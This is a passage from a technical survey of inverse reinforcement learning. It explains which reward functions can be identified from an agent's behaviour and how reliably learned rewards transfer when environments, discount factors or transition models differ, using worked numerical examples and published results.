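Luck in the demonstrations can affect this answer. Suppose that 100 traces contain 75 choices of $a$ but 70 arrivals in G, five more than those choices would produce on average. To match the arrivals, the modelled agent would have to choose $a$ 83% of the time, which requires a weight of 2.68. An observer who instead maximises the probability of the recorded choices still gets 1.83, because this method uses the expected result of each choice rather than the actual one. The difference shrinks as traces accumulate.

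The same loop works when the reward is a table with a separate number for every state and action. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) applies it to several agents that share one reward but act in different environments. In every round, the algorithm plans for each environment, simulates the resulting policies instead of doing the exact forward calculation, and adds up the differences from the demonstrations. It returns the average of the rewards from all rounds. Planning takes most of the computation, because each round requires solving a complete forward problem for every environment.

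### Optimality constraints and Bayesian inference

Ng and Russell's method of 2000 uses no model of random choice. As Cao and colleagues summarise it, the method assumes a deterministic optimal policy and a reward that depends only on the state. The recorded action $a^*$ must then be at least as good as every alternative in each state:

$$\sum_{s'} \big[\Pr(s' \mid s, a^*) - \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\big]\,V(s') \ge 0$$

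Here $V$ is the value of continuing with the observed policy. These conditions are linear in the reward, so a linear program can find the reward that satisfies them and best separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

If the agent in the example always chose $a$, the condition would be $0.6\,w \ge 0$, where $w$ is the value of G, so $w could be zero or any positive number. Choosing $w$ to separate the two actions as widely as possible gives the largest value the observer allows, so its size reflects the observer's limit, not the agent's preference. If the agent chose $b$ even once, both actions would have to be optimal, which forces $w$ to be zero. An agent that picks $a$ three times out of four would therefore appear indifferent to G.

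Under a model of noisy choice, occasional choices of $b$ help the observer by showing how strong the preference is. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) combines such a model with a prior over rewards to infer a posterior distribution, which shows how much uncertainty remains. The modelled agent follows the exponential rule from inverse planning. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call such an agent Boltzmann-rational in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). It values each action as if all its later choices will be perfect, whereas an agent in the causal entropy model takes into account that its later choices will be partly random. The two models agree when there is only one choice to make.

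### All the rewards that fit

The weight of 1.83 depended on the assumption that the agent cares only about reaching G. Without that assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and for a soft-optimal agent we can write all of them down.

Let the reward $r(s,a)$ depend on the action as well as the state, and let $\gamma$ be a *discount factor*, a number that makes a reward received one step later worth $\gamma$ times as much. In the soft Bellman equations, $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging gives

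$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$$

The observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities but not $V$. One might hope that only the true $V$ gives a reward that fits, but any function does. Put an arbitrary $V$ into the formula and calculate $Q$ from the resulting reward. The terms for the next state cancel, leaving $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$. The softened maximum of these values is

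$$\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} = V(s) + \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = V(s)$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. The soft Bellman equations therefore hold, and the agent's policy is the observed one. Cao and colleagues prove that for a discount factor below 1 the equations have no other solution, so each choice of $V$ corresponds to exactly one reward.

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward table has $nk$ entries, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves $n$ numbers in the reward undetermined, one for each state. The formula sets the rationality coefficient to 1. If the observer does not know the coefficient, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, because doubling every reward and halving the coefficient leaves the choices unchanged.

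Setting $V = 0$ everywhere gives the reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Under this reward, the agent prefers the actions it tends to take, regardless of where they lead. Any behaviour can be explained this way, however purposeful it looks.

In the example, let $c$ be how much more the agent likes $a$ itself than $b$, and $w$ the value it places on reaching G. The observed odds require only that $c + 0.6\,w = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. An agent that doesn't value G ($w = 0$, $c \approx 1.10$) fits these odds exactly, as does one with no preference between the actions themselves ($c = 0$, $w \approx 1.83$). The two agents would behave differently if the probabilities of reaching G changed.

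| Liking for $a$ | Value of G | Share of $a$ when $a$ reaches G with 0.8 and $b$ with 0.2 | Both with 0.5 | $a$ with 0.2 and $b$ with 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 75% | 62% | 47% |
| 0 | 1.83 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| −1.10 | 3.66 | 75% | 25% | 4% |

More demonstrations from the original environment cannot separate these rows. If a Bayesian observer gets a definite-looking answer, it comes from the prior. Suppose the prior treats $c$ and $w$ as independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlimited data would fix $c + 0.6\,w$ exactly, but the standard deviation of $w$ would fall only from 1 to 0.86. For an environment in which both actions have even odds of reaching G, the observer would expect $a$ about 69% of the time, with a one-standard-deviation range of 57% to 79%. Different priors would give different figures,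 and no data from the original environment could show which prior was right.

### Shaping and redistribution

Two ways of redistributing reward account for this freedom. *Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of every transition from $s$ to $s'$. Without discounting, for example, the added reward might be 1 for every step towards a target and −1 for every step away from it, so walking in a circle adds nothing overall. Along any trace, the intermediate terms cancel, and if $\Phi$ is zero at the end, the discounted total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. This change is the same for every trace from $s_0$, so the agent has no reason to behave differently.

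The other way to change the reward without changing behaviour requires rewards that also depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues call it *S′-redistribution*. It raises the reward for some results of an action and lowers it for others but keeps the action's expected reward the same, so an agent that must choose before it learns the result behaves as before. They prove that the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent and the causal entropy policy each determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution, and no further.

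The example shows why redistribution does more damage than shaping. If an agent values being in G at 1.83, shaping can move this reward to the moment of arrival, so that the agent collects 1.83 on entering G and nothing for being there. The prediction for even odds is still 50:50, because the agent is still rewarded only if it arrives. Redistribution can then replace the reward on arrival with its average, which is 0.8 × 1.83 = 1.46 for choosing $a$ and 0.2 × 1.83 = 0.37 for choosing $b$, wherever the agent lands. Behaviour in the original environment is unchanged. But the old transition probabilities are now part of the reward, so the agent favours $a$ by 1.10 even when $a$ no longer improves the chance of reaching G.

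Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, redistribution can make the expected reward in the new environment take any value. For example, a reward of 9.1 for landing in G and −29.1 for landing elsewhere gives action $a$ the same average of 1.46 at the old odds. At even odds the average is −10, so an agent that planned with this reward would avoid $a$ almost completely. Knowing all of the agent's $Q$ values would not rule this reward out, since redistribution leaves them unchanged too.

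Their result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, redistribution cannot change it. The example remains ambiguous even under this restriction, because the formula for $r(s,a)$ already averages $V(s')$ with the old probabilities.

How much remains open also depends on what the observer sees. With unlimited data and a correct model of how the data arose, the results of Skalse and colleagues come to this:

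| What the observer knows | What could still be different about the reward |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal, including the scale |
| The choice probabilities of a soft-optimal agent | Shaping and redistribution |
| Unlimited traces from that agent | The same, plus rewards for transitions the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons between all possible pieces of traces | Only rewards for impossible transitions |

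The last row covers a different kind of evidence. A person repeatedly judges which of two recorded pieces of behaviour is better, and errs more often when the two are close in value. The pieces can be single transitions, so these comparisons can separate a liking for $a$ from the value of arriving in G, but only if the errors follow the assumed pattern exactly.

### What a second environment adds

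An observer who sees only behaviour can watch the same agent, or another with the same reward, in a different environment. Suppose that when both actions reach G with probability 0.5, the agent picks $a$ 60% of the time. Since both actions are equally likely to reach G, the liking for $a$ must be $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. The original environment then gives a value for G of (1.10 − 0.41) / 0.6 = 1.16. The comparison leaves undetermined only the amounts of reward that every trace collects whatever the agent does.

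A different discount factor can serve the same purpose. Suppose a second agent has the same reward but discounts arriving in G, one step later, by half. This agent also picks $a$ 75% of the time if the reward is for taking $a$ itself, but only 63% of the time if the reward is for reaching G.

Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They consider two soft-optimal agents with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors, and an observer who knows both policies, both environments and the rationality coefficient. Each policy gives one expression for the reward, with its own unknown function $V$. Setting the two expressions equal produces a system of linear equations. If the environments differ enough for these equations to determine one of the functions up to a constant, the reward is also determined up to a constant. The observer can't determine that constant,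 because adding the same amount to every reward never changes a choice. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if a nontrivial pair of potentials, one for each environment, can turn the same reward into the same shaped reward in both.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an equivalent condition that a computer can check easily. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and $I$ the identity matrix. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

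$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1$$

Multiplying the left half of the matrix by a function $V$ gives $V(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, a change in the reward that cannot be detected from behaviour in the first environment. The right half gives the corresponding change for the second environment. The rank is $2n$ minus the number of independent changes that cannot be detected in either environment. Adding a constant to the reward is always one such change, so the rank is at most $2n-1$.

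Rolland and colleagues randomly generated 100 pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and found the required rank of 35 in every pair. The condition also held for a grid of 100 cells in which a move went astray with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. So the second environment does not need to be unusual, at least when the observer knows both policies exactly.

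If only the discount factor differs, the actions have to influence the next state strongly enough. Specifically, for every non-constant function of the next state, there must be some state in which the choice of action changes the function's expected value. The two-action example would fail this condition if both actions led to G with probability 0.5, because the agent's choice would not affect the next state and so would not depend on the discount factor.

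### Assumptions that replace a second environment

An observer with one environment can instead restrict the reward. If the agent in the example cares only about states, $c$ is zero and G must be worth 1.83 more than the alternative. Cao and colleagues show that such an assumption is sometimes testable. If the agent also had a third action that reached G with probability 0.5, a reward that ignores actions would predict choices in the ratio 3 : 1.73 : 1, with the new action in the middle. Any other ratio would refute the assumption. If the data pass the test, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant, provided the actions meet the same condition as for two discount factors.

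Some environments fail that condition because of their structure. Suppose the states fall into two groups and every move leads from one group to the other. Adding $c$ to all rewards in one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ in the other changes the discounted total by the same amount whatever the agent does, so its behaviour stays the same. The observer can also learn more when the reward stays fixed over a known, finite number of steps, because an agent near the end has less future to consider, much as if it discounted more heavily. Cao and colleagues show that the observer can then recover the reward from one environment if there is a time step at which the agent could be in any state, and if its action sequences lead to sufficiently varied patterns of state visits.

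Economists have faced the same problem in what they call dynamic discrete choice. Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) inferred costs from the decisions of a maintenance manager, Harold Zurcher, about when to replace engines. Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) showed that such choices determine payoffs only after the economist has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice and the payoff of a reference action. In the notation above, setting the reward of $b$ to zero in every state gives

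$$V(s) = -\log \pi(b \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,b]$$

These are $n$ equations for the $n$ free numbers, but the zero is a convention. If it also applies to whatever the agent does in G, reaching G has no value, and the whole preference is attributed to a liking for $a$. The choice of convention matters when an economist wants to predict the effect of a new tax or regulation, which changes the environment but not the payoffs. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique, the argument that people's decision rules change when policy does.

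Another option is to describe the reward with a few features. Rolland and colleagues tried this in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, given its capital and a fluctuating level of productivity. With 400 states and two environments, the matrix needs a rank of 799 but has only 552. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the two environments determined the three weights exactly. The true reward in the model did have that form, but for a real firm the assumption would have to be justified separately.

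### When identification is impossible but prediction is not

The investment model fails the rank test because productivity changes on its own, whatever the firm does. Rolland and colleagues prove that if any part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state, behaviour cannot determine an unrestricted reward, however many agents and environments are observed. For example, an agent may enjoy sunshine a great deal, but if it can neither change the weather nor move somewhere sunnier, that enjoyment never affects its decisions.

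For the same reason, the observer may not need to know about it. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask when every reward that fits two observed environments also gives the right policy in a third. They answer with a second comparison of ranks, which tests whether watching an agent in the third environment would rule out any of these rewards. If it would, at least one of them gives the wrong policy there. Otherwise, they all give the right one.

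They applied the test to a windy grid with 400 states, in which the wind direction is part of the state and changes independently of the agent. The reward was never identifiable, but after four agents in environments with different wind patterns, a fifth added no information. A reward learned from those four agents gave the right policy for a wind pattern that none of them had faced. The researchers conjecture that the number of agents needed depends on how many directions the wind can take. The firm's reward passed the same test. An observer who had seen the firm under productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 could predict its investment under shocks of size 0.6, although the reward was not identifiable without the three features.

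### Transfer from a finite number of demonstrations

All these rank conditions assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when policies are estimated from traces, a pair of environments can pass the test and still be nearly useless. Their example has two states, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for being in state 1. The actions have no effect in one environment, while in the other, one action in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero. Yet if $\beta$ is 0.01, the agent picks the better action only about 50.2% of the time, while an agent with the opposite reward would pick it 49.8% of the time. An observer would need around 50,000 choices in that state to separate these two rates by two standard errors.

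An observer who settled on the opposite reward would fit the behaviour almost perfectly but infer the wrong goal. In a new environment where the agent can decide whether to leave state 1, an agent with the true reward leaves 34% of the time, while the observer would predict 64%.

The two-action example has the same weakness. If $a$ and $b$ have chances of 0.79 and 0.21 of reaching G in the second environment, the log odds of choosing $a$ change only from $c + 0.6\,w$ to $c + 0.58\,w$. The value of G is then the difference between the two log odds divided by 0.02. An error of less than half a percentage point in how often the agent chooses $a$ in one environment shifts the answer by about 1. If both actions are equally likely to reach G in the second environment, the divisor is 0.6, and the same error shifts the answer by about 0.03. An observer using the two similar environments therefore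 needs roughly 900 times as many choices to be equally precise.

The rewards that fit behaviour in one environment form a flat set, such as a line, whose direction is determined by the transition model. The rewards that fit two environments lie where their sets intersect. When two lines are almost parallel, a small error in one moves the intersection a long way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference in direction with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to sets of higher dimension. The smallest principal angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in any environment. The second smallest, $\theta_2$, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

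Suppose both agents come within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the best possible result under the learned reward. Then in any new environment, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward falls short of the best result under the true reward by at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ describe how sharply rewards affect behaviour and how clearly behaviour reflects rewards. When the angle is small, halving it makes the guarantee about four times weaker. The theorem requires both agents to have the same reward, give every action nonzero probability, and visit every state with at least some minimum frequency.

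A reward learned from only one agent still transfers to similar environments. If the odds in the example shift from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.78 and 0.22, a liking for $a$ predicts a share of 75% and the value of G predicts 74%. The bound for this case grows with the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and with the maximum distance between two rewards in the allowed class. The distance matters because a reward with a huge value for G, offset by an equally huge dislike of $a$, would fit the old environment, but its predictions would change sharply after a small change in the odds.

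Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from two simulated agents in a grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. The wind pushed an agent off course with a probability between 0.01 and 1, and each agent supplied between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger winds make any single demonstration harder to interpret, but they also made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then came closer to the true one. The reward learned under stronger winds also worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions' effects were swapped.

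The guarantees are much weaker than these results. To reduce $\hat\varepsilon$ tenfold, the theorem for their algorithm requires about 100 times as many demonstrations of each agent. For the usual entropy, the constant that turns $\hat\varepsilon$ into $\varepsilon$ also grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a largest reward equal to the weight on entropy, two of the constant's factors alone multiply to about $8 \times 10^{15}$. The researchers describe this as a worst case and leave open when a better constant is possible. Using the Tsallis entropy, another measure of randomness, avoids the exponential growth. A transferable reward is hardest to learn from an agent that rarely deviates from its best action.

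Before any of this, the observer has to see the agent in all the relevant states. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) contains a bound on how many demonstrations that takes. If the agent visits $m$ states, and even the rarest appears in a demonstration with probability at least $p$, then the chance that $N$ demonstrations miss at least one of them is at most $m(1-p)^N$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

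$$N \ge \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{p}$$

With 100 states, the rarest of which appears in 1% of demonstrations, 760 demonstrations give 95% confidence of seeing every state at least once. The number of states matters little, since doubling it adds only 69 demonstrations, but if the rarest state is ten times rarer, ten times as many demonstrations are needed. Seeing a state once is far from enough to estimate the choice probabilities there.

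Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can choose suitable environments can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and a constant, even without a model of random choice. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the geometry of principal angles. For its experiments, it generates sets of environments with a chosen target angle. In some sets, all pairs are about equally different, while others have large gaps between pairs, so the choice of environment should matter more.

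These results concern rewards that depend on the current state and action. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) define a corresponding equivalence for rewards with memory. This equivalence reduces to the one for ordinary rewards when the memory has a single state. They leave the number of demonstrations required to future work.

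## When the transition model is missing, wrong or not the agent's own

Three sets of transition probabilities can affect goal inference. The *true dynamics* determine what happens after each action. The *agent's beliefs* about the dynamics determine which action looks best to it. The *observer's model* contains the probabilities the observer uses to infer the goal. The methods covered so far mostly assume that all three agree, but they can differ. For example, a driver may misjudge how slippery an icy road is, and an observer may be wrong about both the road and what the driver believes about it.

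Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, keep the agent's beliefs $P_A$ apart from the true dynamics $P$ when they write down the probability of a trace:

$$\Pr(\xi) = \Pr(s_0)\prod_t \pi_{R,P_A}(a_t \mid s_t)\,\cdot\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The observer has to plan with the agent's transition model $P_A$, even where it is false, to predict the agent's choice, and needs the true model $P$ to predict the result of that choice. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) makes the same distinction for beliefs about the state of the world. It predicts the agent's next action from the agent's belief and goal, and the next state from the world's own transitions.

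In the loop that fits reward weights, the backward planning step must therefore use the agent's beliefs about the dynamics, while the forward step that predicts feature totals must use the true dynamics. If the agent's actions are hidden, the observer also needs the true dynamics to infer which actions the agent probably took.

### What a wrong assumption costs

Take the agent that chooses $a$ 75% of the time, and suppose it cares only about reaching G. If it believes that $a$ and $b$ reach G with probabilities $q_a$ and $q_b$, the odds of three to one mean that

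$$(q_a - q_b)\,w = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

The value $w$ of G therefore depends on what the agent believes. The last column of the table shows how often the agent would choose $a$ if it learned that the true chances are 0.8 and 0.2.

| Believed chances of reaching G with $a$ and $b$ | Value of G that explains the choices | Share of $a$ once the agent learns the true chances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.83 | 75% |
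| 0.6 and 0.4 | 5.49 | 96% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | No value fits | – |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | −5.49 | 4% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | −1.83 | 25% |

An observer who assumes that the agent knows the true chances will always infer 1.83. If the agent believes the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, this is a third of the correct value, but the observer cannot detect the error while the agent's beliefs stay the same. If the agent mistakes each action's chances for the other's, the observer concludes that the agent wants to reach a place it is trying to avoid.

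Using the agent's beliefs to predict outcomes as well as choices causes a different problem. Suppose the observer correctly assigns the agent beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4. In the demonstrations, the agent reaches G 65% of the time. In the observer's model, even an agent that always chose $a$ would reach G only 60% of the time, so the loop keeps raising the weight on G without ever matching the demonstrated 65%.

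### Estimating the dynamics from demonstrations

An observer without a transition model could estimate one by counting what happened after each recorded action, but an agent that consistently picks its best action leaves few examples of the others. With 75 choices of $a$ and 25 of $b$, the estimated difference between their chances of reaching G has a standard error of about 0.09, so a value of 1.83 could easily be estimated as anything from 1.6 to 2.2. If the agent had chosen $b$ only once, the estimated chance of reaching G after $b$ would be either 0 or 1.

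Herman and colleagues get more out of the same traces by using the agent's choices as evidence about the dynamics too. Their method works as follows:

1. Make a first estimate of the dynamics by counting the recorded transitions.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations with the current reward weights and dynamics to get a policy.
3. Work out how a small change in each reward weight and each transition parameter would affect the probability of the recorded actions and transitions.
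4. Adjust all of these numbers to make the demonstrations more probable, and go back to step 2.

Suppose an agent takes a long road around a forest. Even if the data contain no steps in the forest, the detour suggests that moves there are unreliable, because a reliable short cut would save time. The detour might also mean that the agent dislikes forests, and only the rest of the data can help separate the two explanations.

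The researchers tested this on a grid made from a satellite image. Moves succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in the forest. The method predicted new demonstrations better than causal entropy IRL with counted transitions, and needed far fewer demonstrations. It also did better when the researchers transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second image. All forest cells shared one set of transition probabilities and all open cells another, so a few observations gave information about the whole map.

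The method's equations allow the agent to be mistaken about the dynamics, but in this experiment Herman and colleagues set the agent's beliefs equal to the true dynamics. This let the agent's choices and their outcomes inform the same estimate. If a real agent were wrong about the forest, its choices could bias the observer's estimate of the true dynamics towards the agent's mistaken beliefs.

Relative entropy IRL, which Boularias, Kober and Peters introduced in 2011, doesn't need a transition model, but it does need extra traces from a known policy that isn't the expert's. It looks for a distribution over traces that matches the features of the demonstrations while staying close to the traces of a baseline policy. It inherits the 2008 maximum entropy formula's poor treatment of chance, and Herman and colleagues suspect that this is why it did worse than causal entropy IRL in the forest test.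 The comparison was not entirely fair to relative entropy IRL, because no extra traces were available and the researchers had to generate them from an estimated model.

Klein and colleagues' 2012 method turns the problem into classification by finding reward weights that score the recorded action above the alternatives. It needs feature totals for actions the agent never took, which must come from further samples or a rule of thumb. It applies only to agents that always choose the same action in the same state.

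The goal-recognition methods of 2025 and 2026 also work without a written transition model. Mantik and colleagues need access to the environment to train their agents. These agents learn its true dynamics, so the method will misread someone with false beliefs about them. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky learn policies from demonstrations. Those policies reflect the demonstrators' beliefs, so the method works as long as the observed agent shares those beliefs and is pursuing one of the demonstrated goals.

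### When the model is slightly wrong

A small error in the transition model does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed. Skalse and Abate had presumed otherwise in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where they proved only that an observer with the wrong dynamics cannot be sure of finding exactly the right ranking of policies.

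Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences in shaping, redistribution and scale, which never affect behaviour. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. At 0.5, the angle between the standardised rewards is 60 degrees, which they regard as very far apart. Their theorem covers every model of choice that redistribution leaves unchanged, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and causal entropy agents. If the observer's transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible.

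This happens because redistribution can add large rewards that the observer cannot detect, since they cancel out under the observer's probabilities. Suppose $a$ reaches G with probability 0.79, which the agent knows, but the observer's model uses 0.8. An extra reward of 200 for landing in G after $a$ and −800 for landing elsewhere averages zero in the observer's model but −10 in reality. If the observer's error were half as large, doubling both rewards would still give these averages.

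This is a worst case, and such rewards look contrived. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the class of rewards might avoid the problem, provided the class still contains the true one. If the reward can depend only on being in G, and $b$ reaches G with probability 0.21, the observer infers a value of 1.83 instead of the correct 1.89, which is a harmless error. But restriction doesn't always help. Suppose the agent values G at 1.83 and knows that $a$ and $b$ reach it with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. It chooses $a$ 50.9% of the time. An observer who swaps the two probabilities infers a value of −1.83. The observer does have some warning, because it would take about 12,000 choices to tell such a weak preference from chance.

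Assuming the wrong rationality coefficient does no harm, because the inferred reward has the wrong scale but still ranks policies correctly. But a wrong discount factor is as dangerous as wrong dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the practical question as how much of the error someone has to remove, by hand or with a learning algorithm, before the inferences become accurate.

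### Allowing for a mismatch

In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) reached a more encouraging result about a different quantity. They consider a learner that watches an expert in one environment and has to act in another, such as a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations on a car with different technical characteristics. The learner doesn't know the expert's dynamics $T^E$, so it uses its own, $T^L$, and looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did.

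Let $V_1$ be the true reward the learner would collect if it had watched an expert in its own environment, and $V_2$ what it collects after watching one elsewhere. Then

$$|V_1 - V_2| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(T^L, T^E)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of a reward and $d$ adds up the differences in transition probabilities for the worst state and action. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of one percentage point in a two-outcome probability, $d$ is 0.02 and the bound is 1.8, on a scale from −10 to 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 198 on a scale from −100 to 100, which guarantees nothing.

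This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem. Viano and colleagues limit how badly a learner can do in its own environment when it copies the expert's pattern of visits, whereas Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward would rank all policies correctly. A learner can behave well in its own environment with a reward that would lead it to behave badly elsewhere. The learner must also be able to copy the expert's pattern. In the earlier example, no policy could reach G 65% of the time because the model's maximum was 60%. Viano and colleagues give a rank condition that detects such cases.

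A learner that exactly matches how often the expert visits each state can also reproduce the expert's bad luck. In one example, a good action takes the expert to a state worth 1 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth −1 with probability 0.1, while a bad action always leads to the state worth −1. The learner's good action always leads to the state worth 1, so it takes the bad action one time in ten to match the expert's visits.

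To correct this, the robust version of the algorithm introduces an imaginary opponent. With a set probability at each step, the opponent takes control and makes the worst available move. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Find the best policies for the learner and the opponent under the current reward.
2. Calculate how often their combined behaviour visits each state.
3. Adjust the reward to bring these frequencies closer to the expert's.

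At the end, it discards the opponent and keeps the learner's policy. In the example, if the opponent takes control one time in ten, its moves account for all the expert's failures, and the learner always chooses the good action.

The robust algorithm beat standard causal entropy IRL in grid worlds when the expert's environment was much noisier than the learner's. When the expert's environment had little noise, it sometimes did slightly worse because it was too cautious. The user also has to choose how often the opponent takes control. Setting this too low brings back most of the original problem, while setting it too high reduces performance somewhat. Viano and colleagues advise using half the estimated distance $d$, but their main comparison uses the best of four settings. The algorithm also requires a reward that depends only on the state, since the action needed to reach a goal may differ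 between environments.

### Inferring what the agent believes

Neither joint estimation with a shared model nor an imaginary opponent reveals whether the agent itself is mistaken. One could test for this by fitting a separate transition model for the agent together with the reward, but the agent's choices depend on the two in combination. In the two-action example, only the product of $w$ and the believed difference $q_a - q_b$ matters, so doubling one and halving the other leaves behaviour unchanged. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same trade-off in larger problems. Its algorithm can make the expert's actions look better either by raising their reward or by making the expert more optimistic about where they lead. Without a prior or some other restriction, it cannot distinguish a high reward from false optimism.

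Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid this by first watching people do tasks with known rewards. They fit one transition model to all the tasks, choosing the model that makes the recorded actions most probable for a soft-optimal agent. They then use that model in the planning step of ordinary IRL when the reward is unknown.

Suppose an observer knows that G is worth 5.49 in a training task, where the agent picks $a$ 75% of the time. The believed difference must then be 0.2. If the agent picks $a$ 90% of the time in a later task, G must be worth $\ln 9 / 0.2 \approx 10.99$. An observer who assumed that the agent knew the true chances would infer 3.66. The observer cannot recover the individual beliefs from the training task, since 0.9 and 0.7 would fit as well as 0.6 and 0.4.

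In larger problems too, one task is rarely enough. Reddy and colleagues warn that an agent fitted to one task may expect every action to lead straight to the target. Tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same beliefs must explain behaviour in all of them. A second safeguard is to assume that people are confused only about which action does what. The model can then attribute to them false beliefs about what a button does, but not beliefs in impossible moves.

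The first tests used simulated users who misunderstood what their buttons did in a seven-by-seven grid. The method's accuracy increased with the number of training tasks, and was higher when the confusion was the same everywhere than when it varied between cells. In another simulation, users pushed an object around as if it had no inertia, and the method recovered this belief. Standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of the users who misunderstood their buttons, but succeeded when it used the learned beliefs. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as the trade-off would suggest.

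Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as known tasks. People played as though they underestimated gravity, and the model that best explained their actions was a slower version of the game. An assistant used this model to work out where each player expected the craft to go next, then chose the action that would take it there in the real game. With the assistant, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

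The study shows that the inferred model was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players believed in it. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player. Slow reactions could make people play as if the game were slower than it is, and Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the real dynamics but find them too hard to plan with. In the continuous tasks, the models had at most seven parameters, and the researchers say that larger models would need better ways to restrict the possibilities. The researchers also assume that beliefs stay fixed, so the method suits people with some practice better than beginners who are still learning.

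### Attitude to risk

Even an agent with accurate beliefs may not maximise its average reward. Suppose that a safe action is worth 1 and a gamble offers a prize with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. If an agent picks each half the time, then under the soft-optimal model with a rationality coefficient of 1, it must value the gamble at 1 as well. The prize may be worth 2 to an agent that knows the odds and values the gamble at its average reward. It may instead be worth 4, either to an agent that wrongly believes its chance of winning is 0.25 or to a cautious agent that knows the odds but averages over only the worst two thirds of the possibilities. Those two thirds consist of the half that bring nothing and a further sixth that bring the prize, so the cautious agent values the gamble at $(1/6 \times 4)/(2/3) = 1$.

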